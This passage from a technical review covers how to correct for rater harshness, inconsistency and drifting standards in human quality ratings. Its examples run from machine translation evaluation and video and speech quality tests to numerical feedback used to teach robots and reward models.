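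The gap between alphas of 0.70 and 0.32 probably has more to do with the texts than with the annotators. The older collection included a baseline that scrambled words and averaged 35 points, while the best entries averaged over 86. In the newer one, the six sources ranged only from 65 to 82. Alpha falls when the items are closer in quality. Maddela and colleagues partly attribute the lower figure to strong outputs from the language model GPT-3.5. They report alpha only for the z-scores, so neither figure shows how well the annotators' raw scores agreed.

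LENS is trained to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the z-scored rating. Its developers then convert predictions to a scale from 0 to 100 using the area under a normal curve, which puts a z-score of 0 at 50. The simplification system ACCESS had an average raw rating of 73.25 and an average z-score of 0.001, so the conversion turns a fairly good rating into a 50. Z-scores from different collections also aren't comparable. The system T5-3B averaged 65.0 raw points in the newer collection and -0.70 after standardising, while a system in the older collection had a lower raw average, 62.8, but a higher z-score, -0.57. The annotators may have differed between the collections, as well as the texts.

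That does little harm if the metric only has to choose between versions of the same sentence. Maddela and colleagues had a model generate 100 candidate simplifications, scored each with LENS using the other candidates as references, and selected the one with the highest average score. Annotators gave the selected texts 72.8 on average, against 68.7 for the model's ordinary output. When the researchers instead used LENS as a reward during training, the average was only 68.9, while training on an older metric, SARI, reached 70.9. So a metric trained on z-scores can improve another model's output, but the gain depended on how the researchers used it.

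None of this shows whether standardising helped. The main experiments with LENS vary the underlying language model, the number of references and the form of the loss, but the training target is always the z-score. A fair comparison would train the same metric once on raw ratings and once on z-scores. Measuring correlation with new z-scores would favour the model trained on z-scores, so a fairer test would use pairs of texts rated by the same new annotator.

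### Error spans and professional translators

*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Ul Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) repeated the older method on ten German-to-English systems from the 2022 contest. When workers read the translations, the raw and standardised rankings were close, which the researchers attribute to an even distribution of systems across workers. When other workers heard the same translations read aloud, the rankings diverged more, and the system with the best raw average did not have the best z-score. The researchers suggest that the different format may be responsible. Small samples may also have contributed. In the audio version, 48 workers supplied about 5,300 usable ratings, or roughly one task each, so a worker's mean depended heavily on what was in that task.

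Ul Haq and colleagues report that WMT now prioritises professional translators over crowd workers and has them compare a translation with the original text. More recently, it has used error span annotation, a protocol from 2024. Annotators identify errors, classify them by severity, for example as major or minor, and give each segment an overall score, much as in direct assessment.

Marking error spans doesn't stop the overall score from reflecting harshness or a narrow range, but it provides some evidence for the score. If an annotator gives a translation 40 and marks two major errors, colleagues can check whether the errors are there. A 40 with nothing marked looks more like a habit of scoring low. Annotators may also differ in how readily they call something an error, or a major one, so a low score with many marks could come from someone who is strict in both scoring and marking errors.

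## Speech and video quality: estimating rater bias together with item quality

WMT's organisers standardised each person's ratings before averaging them, so the correction did not account for which translations that person had received. Video-quality researchers have developed an alternative that estimates each clip's quality and each viewer's harshness in a single model, so that each estimate accounts for the other.

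In a typical test, viewers watch short compressed clips and rate each one from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). A clip's average rating is its mean opinion score (MOS). Engineers train programs to predict these scores and can then adjust a video encoder to raise the prediction, much as developers use a reward model to tune a chatbot. In *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements*, Li and Bampis (2016) wanted cleaner data for training such programs, including Netflix's metric VMAF.

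### A joint model of clips and viewers

Li and Bampis start from an offset for each viewer, as in the additive account of a rating, and let the amount of noise vary between viewers and between videos:

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_j + v_j\,\varepsilon_{ij} + g_i\,\eta_{ij}.$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of clip $i$ on the rating scale, so it includes the overall mean. $b_j$ is viewer $j$'s offset, and $v_j$ is that viewer's inconsistency. $g_i$ is the ambiguity of the scene, which all versions of the same source video share. For example, rippling water in the dark is harder to rate than a bright blue sky. $\varepsilon_{ij}$ and $\eta_{ij}$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1.

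Li and Bampis object that z-scoring only partly corrects for differences between viewers. If we ignore ambiguity, the variance of a viewer's ratings is roughly the variance of the clips' quality plus $v_j^2$, so the standard deviation that z-scoring divides by reflects both. Suppose that quality has a standard deviation of one point, a careful viewer has an inconsistency of 0.5, and a careless one has an inconsistency of 2. Z-scoring divides their ratings by 1.12 and 2.24, so the careful viewer has twice the influence on the average. The weights that minimise error are proportional to $1/v_j^2$, which would give the careful viewer 16 times the influence.

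Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, drop the ambiguity term to make the model faster and more stable to fit. They look for the qualities, offsets and inconsistencies that make the observed ratings most probable. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of that probability is

$$L = \sum_{(i,j)} \left[-\log v_j - \frac{(y_{ij}-q_i-b_j)^2}{2v_j^2}\right],$$

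where the sum covers only the ratings that exist. The second term penalises ratings that the model predicts badly, but less so for an inconsistent viewer. The first term penalises high inconsistency, since otherwise the model could excuse every bad prediction by calling everyone careless.

The fitting procedure alternates between clips and viewers:

1. Set each $q_i$ to the clip's raw average, and each $b_j$ to the average amount by which the viewer's ratings exceed those clip averages.
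2. Calculate the residuals $y_{ij}-q_i-b_j$, and set $v_j$ to the standard deviation of viewer $j$'s residuals.
3. Set each $q_i$ to the weighted average of the corrected ratings $y_{ij}-b_j$, with weights $1/v_j^2$.
4. Set each $b_j$ to the average of $y_{ij}-q_i$ over the clips that the viewer rated.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the qualities stop changing.

### One update by hand

Suppose four clips have true qualities of 80, 60, 40 and 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. Eve rates clips 10 points too high and Finn rates them 10 points too low. Gita has no offset, but each of her ratings is 20 points too high or too low. Eve never sees the best clip and Finn never sees the worst.

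| Viewer | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Clip 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eve | – | 70 | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Finn | 70 | 50 | 30 | – | 50 |
| Gita | 60 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

All three viewers average 50, so centring subtracts 50 from every rating and doesn't change how the clips compare. The raw averages are 65.0 for clip 1 and 66.7 for clip 2, which is the wrong order. Z-scoring narrows the gap but still leaves clip 2 ahead, at 0.86 to clip 1's 0.84.

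The joint procedure starts from the four raw averages. Eve's ratings differ from them by 3.3, 16.7 and -5, which average to a first offset of 5. Finn's first offset is -5 and Gita's is 0. These offsets have the right signs even though the three raters' means are identical, because Eve rated 20 points higher than Finn on the clips they both saw.

The residuals then give inconsistencies of 8.9 for Eve and Finn and 10.1 for Gita. Gita's ratings therefore count for 0.79 of either colleague's. Clip 1 has a corrected rating of 75 from Finn and 60 from Gita, so its new quality is

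$$\frac{75 + 0.79\times 60}{1.79} = 68.4.$$

| Clip | Raw average | After one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 80 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 65.6 | 60 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 34.4 | 40 |
| 4 | 35.0 | 31.6 | 20 |

One update puts the clips in the right order. Recalculating the offsets from the new qualities moves Eve's from 5 to 6.1 and Finn's from -5 to -6.1. With further rounds, the offsets approach 10 and -10, and Gita's weight approaches zero.

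This result is neater than real data would allow, and it reveals a weakness in the method. The likelihood has no global maximum. If the analyst sets every quality to match one viewer's ratings exactly, $L$ rises without limit as that viewer's $v_j$ approaches zero. The procedure therefore has to find a sensible local maximum, and Li and colleagues stress the importance of good starting values. They start from raw averages, which weight every viewer equally. With many viewers and clips, one person's ratings are less likely to dominate the estimates.

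The model also has no term for differences in how widely raters spread their scores. Ann, Ben and Cara ordered four answers identically but used steps of 10, 20 and 5 points. If the model were applied to their ratings, the first round would give Ann 25 times Ben's weight and 16 times Cara's. Ben and Cara would count as inconsistent only because their steps differ from the average step. Z-scoring handles this case correctly, so the joint model doesn't improve on it in every case.

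### Why viewers have to share clips

Li and Bampis consider a test in which 30 viewers each rate 200 clips. The 6,000 ratings alone can't determine the 200 clip qualities and 30 viewer offsets, because adding 10 to every quality and subtracting 10 from every offset leaves all the predicted ratings unchanged. The analyst has to add one condition, such as requiring the offsets to average zero.

More conditions are needed if the viewers fall into groups that share no clips. Suppose Gita is absent, Finn rates only clips 1 and 2, and Eve rates only clips 3 and 4. Raising the quality of Eve's clips by 30 and lowering her offset by 30 fits her ratings equally well and doesn't affect Finn's. WMT had the same problem with annotators who rated different documents.

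Two viewers' offsets can be compared even if they share no clips, as long as a chain of other viewers connects them. But the comparison is imprecise when the connection is weak. If Eve and Finn were linked only by four shared clips, and each of their ratings had random error of 20 points, the standard error of the difference between their offsets would be about 14 points. With 100 shared clips, it would be about 3. A calibration set guarantees the connection, and the joint model can also use any other overlap.

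Requiring the raters' offsets to average zero means choosing the panel's average standards as the reference. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that bias is relative, so leniency shared by all raters doesn't count as bias. The condition works if the panel represents the intended audience. If most of the panel are experts who dislike compression, their severity lowers the clips' estimated quality, and an ordinary viewer looks lenient.

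### Results from video panels

Li and Bampis tested their model on two sets of ratings. In one, from Netflix, a software fault had shuffled the scores of four viewers. The model estimated high inconsistency for all four and gave their scores little weight. When the researchers deliberately shuffled more viewers' scores, the model's results changed much less than plain averages or averages of z-scores. They also changed less when the researchers deleted ratings at random. The model had no advantage when individual scores were replaced at random across the whole panel, because the errors weren't concentrated in particular viewers.

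Most of these tests compared each method with its own result on the complete data, so a small error means that the method is stable, but not necessarily accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their later comparison of real tests, where the true quality of the clips is unknown.

Their later comparison covered 22 datasets. They judged each model by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit to the ratings and penalises extra parameters. The joint model had the best value on all 22 and gave the narrowest confidence intervals. To check whether the intervals were too narrow, the researchers generated artificial ratings from the fitted models and counted how often a 95% interval contained the quality used to generate them. The figure was usually about 93% or 94%, but on one dataset, MM2 2, it fell to 68.1% with the alternating updates, against 92.1% for plain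 averages under their own model. The joint model had fitted that dataset much better than any other method, so a good fit didn't guarantee reliable estimates of uncertainty.

In ordinary laboratory tests, the joint model and the older corrections produced very similar quality scores. The differences were larger in a crowdsourced Netflix pre-test with about 20 ratings per clip. In the full test, which had about 290 ratings per clip, the researchers compared scores from a random tenth of the ratings with scores from all of them. The joint model was the most consistent, and subtracting offsets before rejecting outlying viewers was better than only rejecting them. The joint model also gave the best agreement overall between laboratories that had rated the same clips. This is good evidence that correcting for individual viewers reduces the number of ratings needed when the panel is noisy. It doesn't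 rule out that the model gives the same minority of viewers too little weight in every sample.

Assuming normally distributed noise is another simplification, since viewers usually choose from five categories. *Modeling Subject Scoring Behaviors in Subjective Experiments* proposes a different model for such discrete scales.

### The ITU procedures

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, publishes recommendations for speech and video quality tests. Its video recommendations have moved from excluding some viewers towards modelling how each viewer rates.

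BT.500, the recommendation for television pictures, rejects viewers based on their outlying scores. A score is outlying if it lies at least two standard deviations from the panel's average for that clip, or about 4.5 if the scores are not roughly bell-shaped. Li and colleagues describe the 2019 edition, which rejects a viewer when at least 5% of that person's scores are outlying and the outliers are fairly evenly divided between high and low. If a viewer has ten outlying scores, a split of six to four leads to rejection and a split of seven to three does not. The rule therefore removes erratic viewers but keeps a harsh viewer whose outlying scores are all low. The threshold can also miss erratic viewers, and in the Netflix data it caught only three of the four people with shuffled scores.

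P.913, a recommendation that covered internet video, added a correction for offsets. The analyst averages each clip's ratings, calculates how far above or below those averages each viewer's ratings are overall, and subtracts that offset from all the viewer's ratings. This is the first step of the joint procedure, without the weights or the repetition. Applied to the ratings of Eve, Finn and Gita, it gives clips 1 and 2 scores of 67.5 and 66.7, which is just enough to correct their order.

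In February 2024, ITU withdrew *Methods for the subjective assessment of video quality* (2021), the last edition of P.913, after moving its content into the 2023 edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023). That edition includes offset removal and the full joint method, the latter under the name "bias-subtracted consistency-weighted MOS". *Statistical Analysis Methods (SAM)*, a page by the Video Quality Experts Group, describes the joint method as weighting individual ratings by the viewer's consistency. ITU approved a newer edition of P.910, *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2026), on 29 July 2026, but has so far released the text only to its registered users.

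The 2023 edition also has an annex on screening viewers by correlation. According to Fora Soft, a video software company, the analyst drops viewers whose ratings correlate weakly with the panel's average. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on offset or spread, so Cara would pass this check despite her very low scores. Dan, who ranked the answers in the opposite order, would fail it whether he was careless or had a different view.

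### Speech predictors that include the listener

Speech researchers use the same idea in neural networks that predict how natural a synthetic voice sounds. Like reward models, these networks learn from human ratings.

MOSNet, an early predictor, ignores individual listeners. It receives a recording $x_i$ and minimises the squared gap between its prediction and the recording's average rating. MBNet keeps that target but adds a second network. As *LDNet* (2021) describes it, one part of MBNet predicts a mean score $f(x_i)$, and the other predicts a correction $g(x_i, j)$ from the recording and the listener's identity. Training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

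$$\alpha\,\big(f(x_i)-\bar y_i\big)^2 + \lambda\,\big(f(x_i)+g(x_i,j)-y_{ij}\big)^2,$$

averaged over the data, where $\bar y_i$ is the recording's average rating. After training, developers can discard the second part and use only $f$.

The correction $g$ is more flexible than an offset because it depends on the recording as well as the listener. It can represent a person who dislikes robotic voices but tolerates background noise. MBNet can therefore learn differences in how listeners rank recordings, which a model with one offset per person would treat as inconsistency. If the developer then uses only $f$, the score omits that information.

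The first error term serves the same purpose as the zero-average condition on offsets. Without it, MBNet could move any amount of the score from $f$ to $g$ and predict the individual ratings equally well. But this term trains $f$ to predict the raw average, which still contains the offsets of the listeners who rated that recording. If there were four and all were lenient, the target is too high.

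*LDNet* criticises MBNet for processing the recording in both parts, since some standards of speech quality don't vary between listeners. Its alternative has an encoder that analyses the recording without reference to the listener, followed by a decoder that receives the listener's identity. *Comparison of Speech Representations for the MOS Prediction System* (2022) gives its basic training objective as

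$$\big(\mathrm{Decoder}(\mathrm{Encoder}(x_i), j)-y_{ij}\big)^2.$$

LDNet uses the listener's identity when it converts its analysis of the speech into a score. It can produce a different score for each listener in the training data, so the developer still has to decide whose score to report for a new recording.

These predictors need to be compared on the same target. In the earlier example, a predictor without the rater's identity could explain at most 25% of the variance in raw ratings, while one that was also given each rater's offset could explain 62.5%, even if it predicted item quality no better. A fair test of whether listener information improves the quality score would compare predictions for new recordings with the average ratings of a balanced panel.

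New listening tests are a further difficulty. *Generalization Ability of MOS Prediction Networks* (2021) notes that earlier predictors, including MBNet, tended to perform poorly on data from other tests. It also reports that individual recordings were harder to score than whole speech systems. A correction learned for one listener is no use when that person isn't on the new panel, which may also have heard a different range of recordings.

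Developers can model groups of listeners instead of individuals, which removes the need for individual identities. *MOS-Bias* (2026) reports that male listeners gave consistently higher ratings than female listeners, and that the gap was largest for poor-quality speech. Ordinary averages, and predictors trained on them, were biased towards the male ratings. The researchers added a branch for gender to their predictor and report better accuracy for each gender and overall.

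The gap between men's and women's ratings depends on quality, so subtracting one offset per group wouldn't remove it. Suppose men rated the worst speech 0.4 points higher than women did and the best speech the same. Subtracting the average gap of 0.2 from the men's ratings would leave them 0.2 above the women's on the worst recordings and put them 0.2 below on the best. The gap could come from different uses of the scale, or men may really have found the poor recordings less unpleasant. Predicting both groups' ratings more accurately doesn't show which explanation is right, but it lets a developer see the disagreement before averaging the ratings.

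### A careful viewer with a minority view

The joint model assumes that everyone is trying to measure the same quality. In the example, perhaps clips 2 and 4 have smooth motion, clips 1 and 3 have sharp images, and Gita cares more about motion. Even if she gave the same four ratings every time, the procedure would assign her a high inconsistency, because it measures her distance from the other viewers' ordering rather than her own reliability.

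The loss of influence can be large. Suppose 25 viewers rate many clips, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points. Twenty viewers agree apart from that error. The other five share a view that differs from the majority's by an amount that varies from clip to clip, with a standard deviation of one point. The five have 20% of the influence in a plain average but about 5% after consistency weighting, although they are as careful as everyone else.

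Researchers in this field can reply that viewers rarely disagree in this way about compressed video. *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)* (Pérez, Janowski and colleagues, 2021) reviews evidence that random factors explain most of the apparent differences between people. Viewers' offsets were quite stable, with a standard deviation of 0.34, and viewers tended to agree on which of two clips was better. An analysis of 60 tests estimated that two laboratories would reach significant but opposite conclusions about a pair of clips about 0.17% of the time.

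I find this convincing for typical compression faults. The laboratory comparison is weaker evidence about individuals, because two panels that each contain the same small minority will produce similar averages. Pérez and colleagues also mention exceptions. Experts were more critical than other viewers at low bit rates and used more of the scale, and the joint model would partly count this wider spread as inconsistency. In a study of image denoising, experts and non-experts ordered two of the systems differently, although later analyses suggest that such differences mostly disappear after accounting for statistical ties. In a test that grouped photographs by topic, one of 16 people had noticeably different offsets for different topics, apparently because of that person's taste in photographs.

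Repeated ratings can separate a minority view from carelessness. Pérez and colleagues asked people to rate the same 110 clips ten times, preferably on different days, and 20 of them finished. Ten of the clips came from an earlier test with known average ratings, so the researchers could use them to estimate each person's offset. Their aim was to find out whether a few people with many repetitions could replace a full panel, but the design also suggests a check on consistency weights. If $d_j$ is the standard deviation of a viewer's lasting disagreement with the consensus, then

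$$\text{variance of residuals} = v_j^2 + d_j^2, \qquad \text{variance of the change between two repeats} = 2v_j^2.$$

In the panel of 25, the change between repeats would have a variance of 0.5 for every viewer, but the residuals would have a variance of about 0.25 for the majority and over 1 for the minority. Weights based on the repeats would give all 25 viewers equal influence, while still reducing the influence of someone whose ratings changed at random.

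## Scalar feedback to a learning robot: one teacher whose scale moves

The joint model of clips and viewers gives each viewer one offset for the whole test. This simplification is reasonable for video tests because the clips don't change in response to the ratings. In interactive reinforcement learning, a human teacher watches a robot or simulated agent and rates its actions, and the agent uses the ratings as its reward. The agent's behaviour and the teacher's standards can both change during the session, so a 6 from the same teacher may not mean the same at the end as at the start.

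### The same hundred clips, twice

Developers have mostly used binary feedback ("good" or "bad") to teach robots because they expected numerical ratings to be noisy. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested that expectation with 90 Mechanical Turk workers. Half clicked "good" or "bad", and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10.

Each worker watched 200 three-second clips of a partly trained robot arm trying to press a green button. Each clip showed one movement, and the first 100 clips made up six attempts, three successful and three failed. The second 100 clips were identical to the first, so any change in a worker's ratings the second time came from the worker. The researchers didn't tell the workers about the repetition, and three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand hadn't noticed it.

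| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Average self-agreement | Agreement between random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

(The last column assumes that all answers are equally likely.)

With a tolerance of two points, the difference between binary and scalar feedback disappears. That tolerance is generous, since it accepts anything from 3 to 7 as a match for a 5. But the workers still agreed with themselves far more often than if they had answered at random, so their ratings reflected stable judgments.

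Their averages were less stable. Yu and colleagues counted a shift when a worker's average moved by more than 0.5 points, or when the share of "good" answers moved by more than five percentage points. Of the 45 people who gave numbers, 41 shifted, 25 of them upwards. Of the 45 who gave binary answers, 33 shifted, although random changes of mind would push roughly three in ten past the threshold. The significance tests are better evidence. After correction for multiple testing, 27 people in the scalar group and 15 in the binary group rated the two identical halves differently. Most people who used the 0–10 scale therefore changed how they rated within about half an hour, while the robot's behaviour stayed the same.

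### How STEADY processes the ratings

Yu and colleagues wanted to use these numbers with TAMER, an older algorithm that learns to predict the teacher's rating of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. TAMER performs poorly when no rating is negative. Subtracting 5 from every rating solves this only if the teacher regards 5 as neutral. Their method, Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics (STEADY), instead infers the line between praise and criticism from the teacher's own ratings:

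1. Put those of the first 20 ratings that are above their average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. Try each new rating in both groups, and keep it in the one that leaves the groups further apart. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the ratings in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other group.
3. Give the rating a weight that depends on its position relative to the centres of the two groups.
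4. If the rating lies within three standard deviations of both centres, move the lowest positive rating to the negative group and the highest negative rating to the positive group, unless the new rating is itself that extreme.
5. Use the weight as the reward, with a plus sign for the positive group and a minus sign for the negative group.

Suppose that 30 positive ratings average 8, 10 negative ratings average 4, and the groups don't overlap. The distance between the groups is then the difference between their averages, 4. Adding a new rating of 6 to the positive group would reduce the distance to 3.94, and adding it to the negative group would reduce it to 3.82, so STEADY counts the 6 as praise. For a 5, the distances would be 3.90 and 3.91, so it narrowly counts as criticism. Z-scoring would make the 6 negative, because it is below the teacher's overall average of 7. STEADY can keep most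 of a generous teacher's ratings positive, whereas subtracting the average always makes some of them negative.

The weight of a rating is

$$w = 1 \pm A + B,$$

where $A$ is the share of the rating's own group that lies between the two centres, and $B$ is the share that lies between the rating and its own group's centre. The sign is plus if the rating is on the side of its centre away from the other group, and minus if it is on the side facing it. If the positive ratings follow a normal distribution around 8 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a 9 gets a weight of 1.74 and a 7 gets 0.75. But a 6 gets 0.91, more than the 7, even though it is closer to the negative group. This seems to contradict the purpose of the weights, which is to express how confident the algorithm should be in the label.

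STEADY also never discards old ratings. Late in a long session, a change in the teacher's standards would move the dividing line only slowly.

### Results on the robot

For each way of processing the feedback, Yu and colleagues trained 45 TAMER models, each on one worker's ratings, and ran every model ten times on the real robot. They scored the runs with the task's own reward, which ranged from -50 to 14.

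| Feedback used for training | STEADY's average advantage |
|---|---|
| Binary | 4.22 |
| Numbers, split into good and bad at 5 | 4.99 |
| Numbers minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Numbers, split at the average of the last 20 | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Ratings with only the midpoint subtracted did slightly worse than binary feedback, so their extra detail helped only after further processing. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of STEADY's dividing line from that of its weights.

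The moving average is the closest of these methods to standardising over a recent window, and it did worst, even though the researchers chose its window length of 20 after trying lengths from 1 to 200. It did about one point worse than a fixed split at 5, which also discards the size of the ratings. A likely reason is that the window covered little more than one attempt, since six attempts filled 100 clips, or about 17 clips each. Most movements in a successful attempt are good, but some must still fall below the recent average and count as bad.

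The researchers recorded the robot's movements before the workers rated them and used the ratings for training afterwards, so the robot wasn't learning while it was being rated. The experiment therefore shows that a teacher's scale can move even when the robot doesn't change, but it doesn't show how well STEADY works when the teacher is reacting to the robot's progress.

### Praise that depends on earlier behaviour

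Six years earlier, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues had shown that teachers do react to a learner's earlier behaviour (*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, 2017). They asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the fastest route that avoided certain cells. After each step, the teacher moved a slider between -50 (punishment) and 50 (reward). The dog behaved badly, passably or well for two rounds, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the passable route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary.

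The first step of that round was identical for everyone. People whose dog had behaved badly gave it an average of 9.8, those whose dog had been passable gave it -18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it -10.8. Only the first group differed significantly from the others. Teachers rewarded the step when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour and punished it otherwise.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the advantage function from reinforcement learning,

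$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its current way of choosing actions. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the future reward it can expect in situation $s$ if it takes action $a$ and then follows the policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ is what it can expect if it follows the policy from $s$ onward. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 5 and 8. The middle action has an advantage of about 3 if the agent nearly always takes the worst one, but about -3 once the agent has learned to take the best one. Praise for the best action also fades towards zero as the agent comes to take it routinely.

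The fit isn't exact, because people punished a dog that repeated its passable behaviour, when it should have received feedback of about zero. They may have been comparing its behaviour with the fastest route, which the instructions had asked for, as well as with its past behaviour.

An algorithm designed for feedback on a fixed scale can learn the wrong behaviour when praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession. They then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. Because one reward was less than the earlier total, TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying still, and the robot moved forward.

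Teachers may even adapt to progress that isn't happening. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on people teaching robots. In some experiments the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and responsiveness still led people to change how they taught. The review covers demonstrations and corrections more than ratings, so it doesn't show how far a teacher's rating scale would move.

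### Four explanations for a changed average

A small example shows why a teacher's recent average is hard to interpret. Suppose a robot performs five actions whose true quality is 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and the teacher gives exactly those ratings. Later it performs five more actions. In the table, a rise of 2 in the teacher's standards lowers every rating by 2.

| What happened | Change in quality | Change in standards | Average rating, early and late | Correction the late ratings need |
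|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot got worse | -2 | 0 | 6, then 4 | 0 |
| Teacher became stricter | 0 | +2 | 6, then 4 | +2 |
| Robot improved, but standards rose more | +1 | +3 | 6, then 4 | +3 |
| Robot improved | +2 | 0 | 6, then 8 | 0 |

The teacher's ratings are identical in the first three rows, so no formula that uses only the ratings can choose the right correction. Z-scoring each batch separately gives both batches the same scores in every row (-1.41, -0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41), which implies that quality never changed. That is true only in the second row. Z-scoring the whole session with a single mean keeps the difference between the batches, including any part that came from a change in the teacher's standards.

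In the last row, the teacher's standards stayed the same, but an action of quality 7 has a z-score of 0.71 in the early batch and -0.71 in the late one. A reward model trained on both batches can do no better than predict the average of each action's z-scores. Actions of quality 8 and 9 then both score 0.71, because the 8 was outstanding in the early batch and ordinary in the late one. Standardising over a window has made the reward model unable to distinguish two actions that the teacher rated differently.

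Whether this matters depends on the learning algorithm. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), directly changes the probabilities of the agent's actions. It still learns in the right direction, on average, if the feedback equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus any amount that doesn't depend on the action. The average of the preceding ratings is the same whichever action the agent takes next, so subtracting it is much less of a problem for COACH than for TAMER or a reward model, which treat a score as a lasting property of an action.

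### Showing the teacher old clips again

The repeated clips in Yu and colleagues' experiment suggest a way to tell the rows of the table apart. If the teacher occasionally rates old clips again, the change in those ratings measures the change in standards. In the third row, the early clips would now average 3 instead of 6. Adding 3 to the late ratings would raise their average from 4 to 7, one point above the early clips' original average, revealing the improvement.

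This requires a fair number of repeats. The agreement figures imply that a person's two ratings of the same clip typically differed by about 2 points. With ten repeated clips, the estimated change in standards would have a standard error of about 0.6, small enough to detect a change of 3 points but not half a point.

In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), when a teacher scores a new attempt from 0 to 10, the interface shows similar attempts they have already scored and lets them revise those scores. The algorithm then turns the scores into pairs. A teacher's offset cancels within a pair only if it was the same for both scores, so revising old scores helps when the algorithm pairs them with new ones.

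Liu and colleagues also make the algorithm less certain about pairs with similar scores, but with their settings, it still turns a one-point difference into a 94% probability that the higher-scored attempt is better. If teachers were as inconsistent as Yu and colleagues' workers, the figure should be closer to 70%, though this comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Most of Liu and colleagues' tests also used a simulated teacher, whose standards can't drift because it converts the task's true reward into a score by a fixed formula.

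Another option is to ask a question whose answer depends less on the teacher's standards. *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (2024) had people estimate what percentage of a task a robot had completed, and compared their answers with other people's ratings from 0 to 100. A teacher who has become stricter about technique can still agree that the robot is halfway through making the tea. But the percentage measures progress rather than quality, so it can't fully replace the rating.

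### Ratings as categories

In rating-based reinforcement learning, which White and colleagues introduced in 2024, a teacher sorts short segments of behaviour into categories such as "bad", "average" and "good", and a reward model learns from these labels. According to *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the method handles a teacher's severity by rescaling the reward model's scores within each training batch to run from 0 to 1, then placing the category boundaries so that each category contains as many segments as the teacher put there. If the teacher called eight of ten segments bad, the upper boundary of "bad" goes just above the eight lowest scores.

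This adapts the boundaries to a harsh teacher without changing the teacher's labels. It doesn't solve changing standards, because if a batch mixes early and late ratings, the same behaviour may have two different labels, and one set of boundaries can't fit both.

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, used Google's Gemini model as the rater and met another difficulty. Early in training, Gemini rated nearly everything "bad". Many batches contained only one category, which disrupted the choice of boundaries, and the reward model tended to predict the most common label for everything. The team made sure that every batch included every category and gave rare categories more weight. This preserved the low average, which accurately described an untrained agent, whereas z-scoring would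 have turned the least bad attempts into positive examples.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the original method for ignoring the order of the categories and adds a version that predicts the rating as a number. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order. Its method, R4, takes one segment from each category, ranks the segments by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each segment's rank and its category. In a study with human raters on two robotic tasks, R4 did better than the original method, even though participants varied widely.

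R4 also lets the categories change. Early on, it divides poor behaviour into several levels so that the agent can learn from small differences. As the agent improves, it merges these levels into one "low quality" category. Kharyal and colleagues compare this to the way people adjust their internal standards over time. But R4's mathematical guarantees assume that the teacher has one fixed reward function and applies it without error. If a teacher calls a clumsy walk "good" in the first hour and a better one "neutral" in the third, no single reward function can match both labels.

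### Changes in the rater's own state

A rater's judgments could also drift for reasons unrelated to the learner. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people who compare chatbot answers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The paper presents a hypothesis, predictions and an audit plan, but no data from raters. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

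Their illustrative calculation shows why a small effect could matter. If 20% of comparisons come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points, the overall probability rises by 3 points. If the two answers were otherwise equally popular, a Bradley-Terry model would then put their rewards about 0.12 apart. More data wouldn't remove this shift, because the shift always favours the same kind of answer.

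The proposed pilot would check whether software can reliably measure the predicted style in answers from three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. It wouldn't test whether stressed raters caused that style. Researchers would need a controlled experiment to test that, or each rater's record over time, including which distressing material the person had seen. Companies rarely release such records.

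Standardising wouldn't correct this kind of drift even if the raters gave numbers, because the stress would change which answer a rater scores higher.

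## Five-point scales and small expert panels: ranks, filters and comparisons

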